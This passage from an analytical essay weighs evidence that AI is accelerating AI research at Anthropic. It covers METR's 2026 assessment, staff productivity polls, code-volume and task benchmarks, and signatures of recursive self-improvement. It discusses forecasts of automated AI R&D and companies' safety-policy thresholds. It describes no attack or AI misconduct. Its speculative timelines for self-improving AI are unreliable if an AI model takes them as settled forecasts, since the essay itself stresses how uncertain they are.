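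Naam's main objection is that test scores overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. He estimates that models reach 80 percent success on research tasks at Google and OpenAI only when the tasks take about nine and 16 minutes, respectively. METR's *Notes* similarly report that roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

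A constant gap of this kind affects the level of ability but not its growth rate. If the real horizon is always 33 times shorter than the measured one, it reaches any given length about five doublings later, or 18 months at the present pace, but it doubles just as often. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Five months is a short period for estimating a slope, but if the difference lasted, progress on tests would be overstating the speed-up in useful work.

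Unreleased models make a second break look more likely. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. METR's study of Anthropic included those models and estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay fitted the same scores with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Allowing for a jump reduces the estimated speed-up from 90 percent to 63 percent.

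## Measurements inside the AI companies

AI companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, and public scores can't measure how much of the companies' research AI does. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data on both. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence yet that AI is speeding up AI research, though outsiders can't check most of it.

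### What METR could examine

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Zvi, who quotes their findings at length, reports that they received information including test scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with two researchers who measure the company's acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

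The unreleased models matter most because they extend the record beyond the models the public has seen. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the removed evidence. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together. The published result therefore relies more on METR's judgment than on measurements that others can repeat.

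METR has some independence from AI companies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to look fast-moving to investors and safe to regulators. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result.

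### Twice the earlier pace

METR's main statistical evidence is that Anthropic's own version of the ECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a simpler version, that Anthropic made as much progress on tests in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

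METR's overall judgement is less precise. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this view to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, and NDTV mentions some disagreement within the team.

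The wider range is reasonable because the statistical interval leaves out several possible errors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 percent faster than measured in those years, a ratio of 1.9 falls to 1.6.

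The choice of starting date could also matter, because public scores had already sped up in 2024. If Anthropic's models had followed the ECI, gaining 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year after that, they would have gained 26.5 points between October 2023 and October 2025, or about 13 a year. Continuing at 15 points a year would then look like a speed-up of 13 percent. The 2024 speed-up can therefore explain only a small part of the later one.

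Release delays could also distort the trend. If a chart dates older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of their training, the newest appear too early. With a three-month delay, a year on the chart contains 15 months of progress, so steady growth looks 1.25 times as fast as before. The delay would have to be nearly 11 months to produce the whole 1.9-fold increase.

Successive estimates have risen. In September, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi. The Haiku 5.5 report gave 1.7, and METR got 1.9 after it included newer unreleased models. The increase is consistent with a pace that is still rising, but the three estimates share most of their data, so they don't confirm it independently.

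These figures cover only Anthropic. The best public score from any company has grown by about 16 points a year since August 2025, hardly faster than before. Both findings could be right if Anthropic's unreleased models are far ahead of the public ones. A company improving at 1.9 times a rate of 15 points a year would gain about 28 points in a year, 12 more than the best public score gains. A gap that large should appear in public scores once Anthropic or a rival releases models that strong.

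### Training compute and the other possible causes

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute has grown quickly for years, and that steady growth helps keep scores rising at their usual pace. For compute to make them rise faster, its growth would have had to speed up. METR saw Anthropic's unpublished figures for many kinds of training and concluded that this had not happened.

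If METR is right, everything other than training compute must have improved by much more than a factor of two. The size of the change can be estimated from the industry-wide figures, with training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. Together they amount to 3.9 doublings of "effective compute" a year. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, that gives about 18 points a year, reasonably close to the 15 that Epoch measured. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress:

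| Pace of progress compared with before | Doublings of effective compute per year | Doublings from training compute | Doublings from algorithms | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3 times |
| 1.3 times | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 7 times |
| 1.9 times | 7.4 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 34 times |
| 3 times | 11.7 | 2.3 | 9.4 | About 680 times |

"Algorithms" here includes better training data and better ways of using a finished model. Even so, a 34-fold gain in a year would be extraordinary, and a 680-fold gain is hard to believe. Anthropic's figures may differ from the industry's, and gaining a point on the index may now take less improvement than it used to. But the calculation is a reason to take the lower half of METR's range more seriously than the upper half.

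Ruling out training compute leaves other outside inputs as possible explanations. Anthropic also uses computing power for experiments and for running AI agents, and it has hired more people. METR had data on agent spending and staff numbers, but its published statement of confidence covers only training compute.

METR's least certain number is its estimate that AI causes about 80 percent of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the estimate implies that the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's extra contribution. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. One cause may have started the faster growth and another sustained it, and a chart of scores can't separate their effects. Similarly, larger chips, finer lines and cleverer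 design all contributed to Moore's single straight line.

### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, and then remarked that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was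 occurring."

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. It attracts attention because crossing a threshold may have consequences under a company's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the later findings put Anthropic past its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

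Anthropic's statement and METR's estimate also conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what the same company would achieve today without AI, while METR compared today's pace with an earlier one. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before but would be 1.2 times as fast without AI's extra help. AI then makes the present pace about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which is below two, as Anthropic claimed.

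Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though by how much was hard to determine. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the exact causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster too. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood under its safety policy.

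His argument for secrecy is reasonable, but it means that the more a piece of evidence would help explain the acceleration, the more likely Anthropic is to withhold it. Outside researchers can then confirm that scores rose faster but can't test the explanation, and any forecast of further acceleration depends on that explanation.

### Why twelvefold gains are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the test scores show. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

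In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. The 16 programmers worked on software projects they knew well, and for each of 246 tasks METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports this slowdown.

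The trial shows that honest, experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. It doesn't show that AI slows anyone down now, because it tested tools from early 2025. The participants thought a task took 80 percent of its normal time when it took 119 percent, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of only about 1.5. Correcting a reported twelvefold gain for the same error would still leave an eightfold gain.

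Most of the gap between twelvefold and twofold must therefore have other causes, and one is the choice of tasks. A researcher might use AI to make a set of charts in one hour that would have taken 12 hours by hand. If the researcher would never have spent 12 hours on those charts, the company has not gained 11 hours of useful work. Staff who think mainly of the jobs they now give to AI will also overlook the meetings, decisions and waiting that still take as long as before.

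Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well with its present AI or with no AI but employees who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and programming. Few people who answer a quick poll have that comparison in mind. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

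How the companies survey their staff adds to the uncertainty. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and said that in its own experience well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

A twelvefold gain in people's work could also be real and still only double the pace of research. Take the earlier example in which computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and thinking for one third. The effect of faster thinking on research is then its cube root:

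| Gain in the researchers' own work | Gain in research input with the same chips |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 2.3 times |
| 27 times | 3 times |

METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they are weak support for that estimate. In the table, any answer from four to 27 corresponds to a speedup within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the polls could hardly have contradicted the estimate.

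### Code, tasks and the share that AI leads

Companies also count what AI produces, which avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

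Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold increase means for research as a whole (Kwa 2026). He assumed that new code is as good and as concise, line for line, as code written before 2025. Under that assumption, coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output in every model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

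His assumption about code quality matters a great deal. If research output rises with the square root of the amount of useful code, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive. But if half of that code is padding, the researcher is only twice as productive, and if three quarters of it is padding, only 1.4 times as productive. AI models often write longer programs than people would, so some padding is likely.

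Tests on set tasks measure the models' abilities more directly. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, so the speedup doubled about every 2.7 months.

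Inefficient programs leave more room for speedup, and engineers have already worked hard on the code for Anthropic's largest training runs. The 52-fold result therefore does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware also points out that nobody outside the company had audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after it filed to sell shares.

The closest figure to a direct measure of automation is the share of AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic put it at 26 percent in August 2026, up from below 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so part of the increase could come from lenient scoring. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, critics cite the 26 percent figure as a sign of recklessness.

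Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it is too small to explain a doubling. If it is a share of working time, and that work no longer needs people at all, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 1.35. To double the overall speed, people would also have to do the other 74 percent about one and a half times as fast. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that AI working alone will soon matter more.

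Two readings six months apart are also weak evidence of when AI will do nearly everything. Extending a straight line from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August gives 51 percent by February 2027 and full automation a year later. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and such a curve through the same two points gives 92 percent by February 2027. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from the data that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that automation will be nearly complete by the end of that year. His dates are possible, but they depend on the chosen curve at least as much as on the data.

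### Results from ordinary research work

The strongest contrary evidence also comes from inside the companies. In his readings of September and November 2026, Naam found that models could reliably complete research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that OpenAI's figure was rising slowly. If he is right, AI was improving much faster on tests than at the work required for a self-reinforcing loop.

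A short horizon would not by itself prevent a breakout. If a 16-minute horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as the horizon on METR's test tasks does, it would reach a 40-hour work week in a little over two years, around the end of 2028. Starting from nine minutes would add three months. Naam's finding of slow growth is stronger evidence against a breakout, because a horizon that hardly grows would not reach 40 hours.

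That finding covers only a few months. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, in which case its success rate could stay flat even as its ability rises. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would avoid this problem, but models might then become good at those particular tasks.

METR's assessment and Naam's reading also overlap less than the headlines suggest. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and found that people still direct the research. An assistant that is reliable for 15 minutes at a time can save a researcher a lot of work without being able to run a project. The two accounts do disagree about what comes next. If AI improves only at well-specified tasks, people will remain the bottleneck and the gains from assistance will level off.

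METR's study of the NanoGPT speed contest adds to the doubts about AI working alone. The contest should suit AI agents, because each attempt costs little and can be judged by timing it, but their progress soon levelled off while human contributors kept finding gains. Each 1 percent cut in training time cost the human contributors about $2,500. At that rate, halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts and cost about $170,000.

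Anthropic's 52-fold result also came from a test of speeding up training code, but Anthropic's starting code probably contained far more obvious waste than the NanoGPT code, from which contestants had already removed most of it. Current models seem very good at applying known improvements and much weaker at finding new ones. A company's own research involves both kinds of work, so AI could produce a large gain at first, as it clears up inefficiencies that nobody had time to fix, and a smaller one later.

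NanoGPT is a single small model, though, and the contest tests agents that work without people. It is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up a researcher who chooses the direction and lets AI do the rest, which is how Anthropic got most of its reported speed-up. It also doesn't cover the unreleased models on which METR's higher estimate depends.

### Checking the five signatures

By November 2026, the internal evidence supported some of the patterns expected from a self-reinforcing speed-up much better than others:

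| Signature | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays faster after the first surprise | Seen at Anthropic | Three further unreleased models after Mythos |
| Several independent measures speed up | Not seen | Published figures rely mostly on one index and staff reports |
| Outside inputs don't account for the extra growth | Seen for training compute, not measurable for other inputs | METR's reading of unpublished data |
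| Doubling times go on shrinking | Not seen | One year of faster growth, with no reliable trend inside it |
| Progress speeds up most where AI does more of the research | Not measurable | Anthropic has published no comparison between fields |

The first is the clearest, because dprkay's fit shows faster growth even after allowing for a jump at Mythos. But the later models come from one company over a few months, and a new training method could produce the same pattern, as one did across the industry in 2024.

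METR may have seen the second signature. It had Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, which are a fairly independent check on test scores, and Zvi reads METR's wording as a hint that the unpublished evidence is stronger than the published evidence. He may be right, but readers who can't see the unpublished evidence should give it less weight than METR does. Public measures don't yet agree with the index. The length of tasks that models can complete in METR's tests has doubled at about the same rate since 2024, and Naam finds slow progress on real work.

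Figures for experiments, data and staff are missing for the third signature. Some of Anthropic's growing spending on computing pays for AI agents that do research. Any of that money that comes from revenue would be part of the loop, but nobody has published how much comes from revenue and how much from investors.

A single average can't reveal the fourth signature. Suppose Anthropic's pace jumped to 1.9 times its old value in October 2025 and stayed there, or instead rose evenly from 1 to 2.8 times that value over the year. Total progress by October 2026 would be the same in both cases. But the following year would bring 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace in the first case, and 3.7 in the second if the pace rose evenly by the same amount again.

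Halfway through the year, the two cases would have differed by only three or four points on an index that normally gains 15 a year. Errors of two or three points in individual scores could easily hide the difference. Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that requires the pace to keep rising. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

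Anthropic could make the fifth signature measurable more easily than the others. It gave METR both surveys of AI use by team and records of progress in separate areas, including initial model training, reinforcement learning and the cost of running models. Comparing how much each area sped up with how much its researchers relied on AI would test METR's 80 percent estimate directly. Anthropic could publish that comparison as an index without describing the methods behind it.
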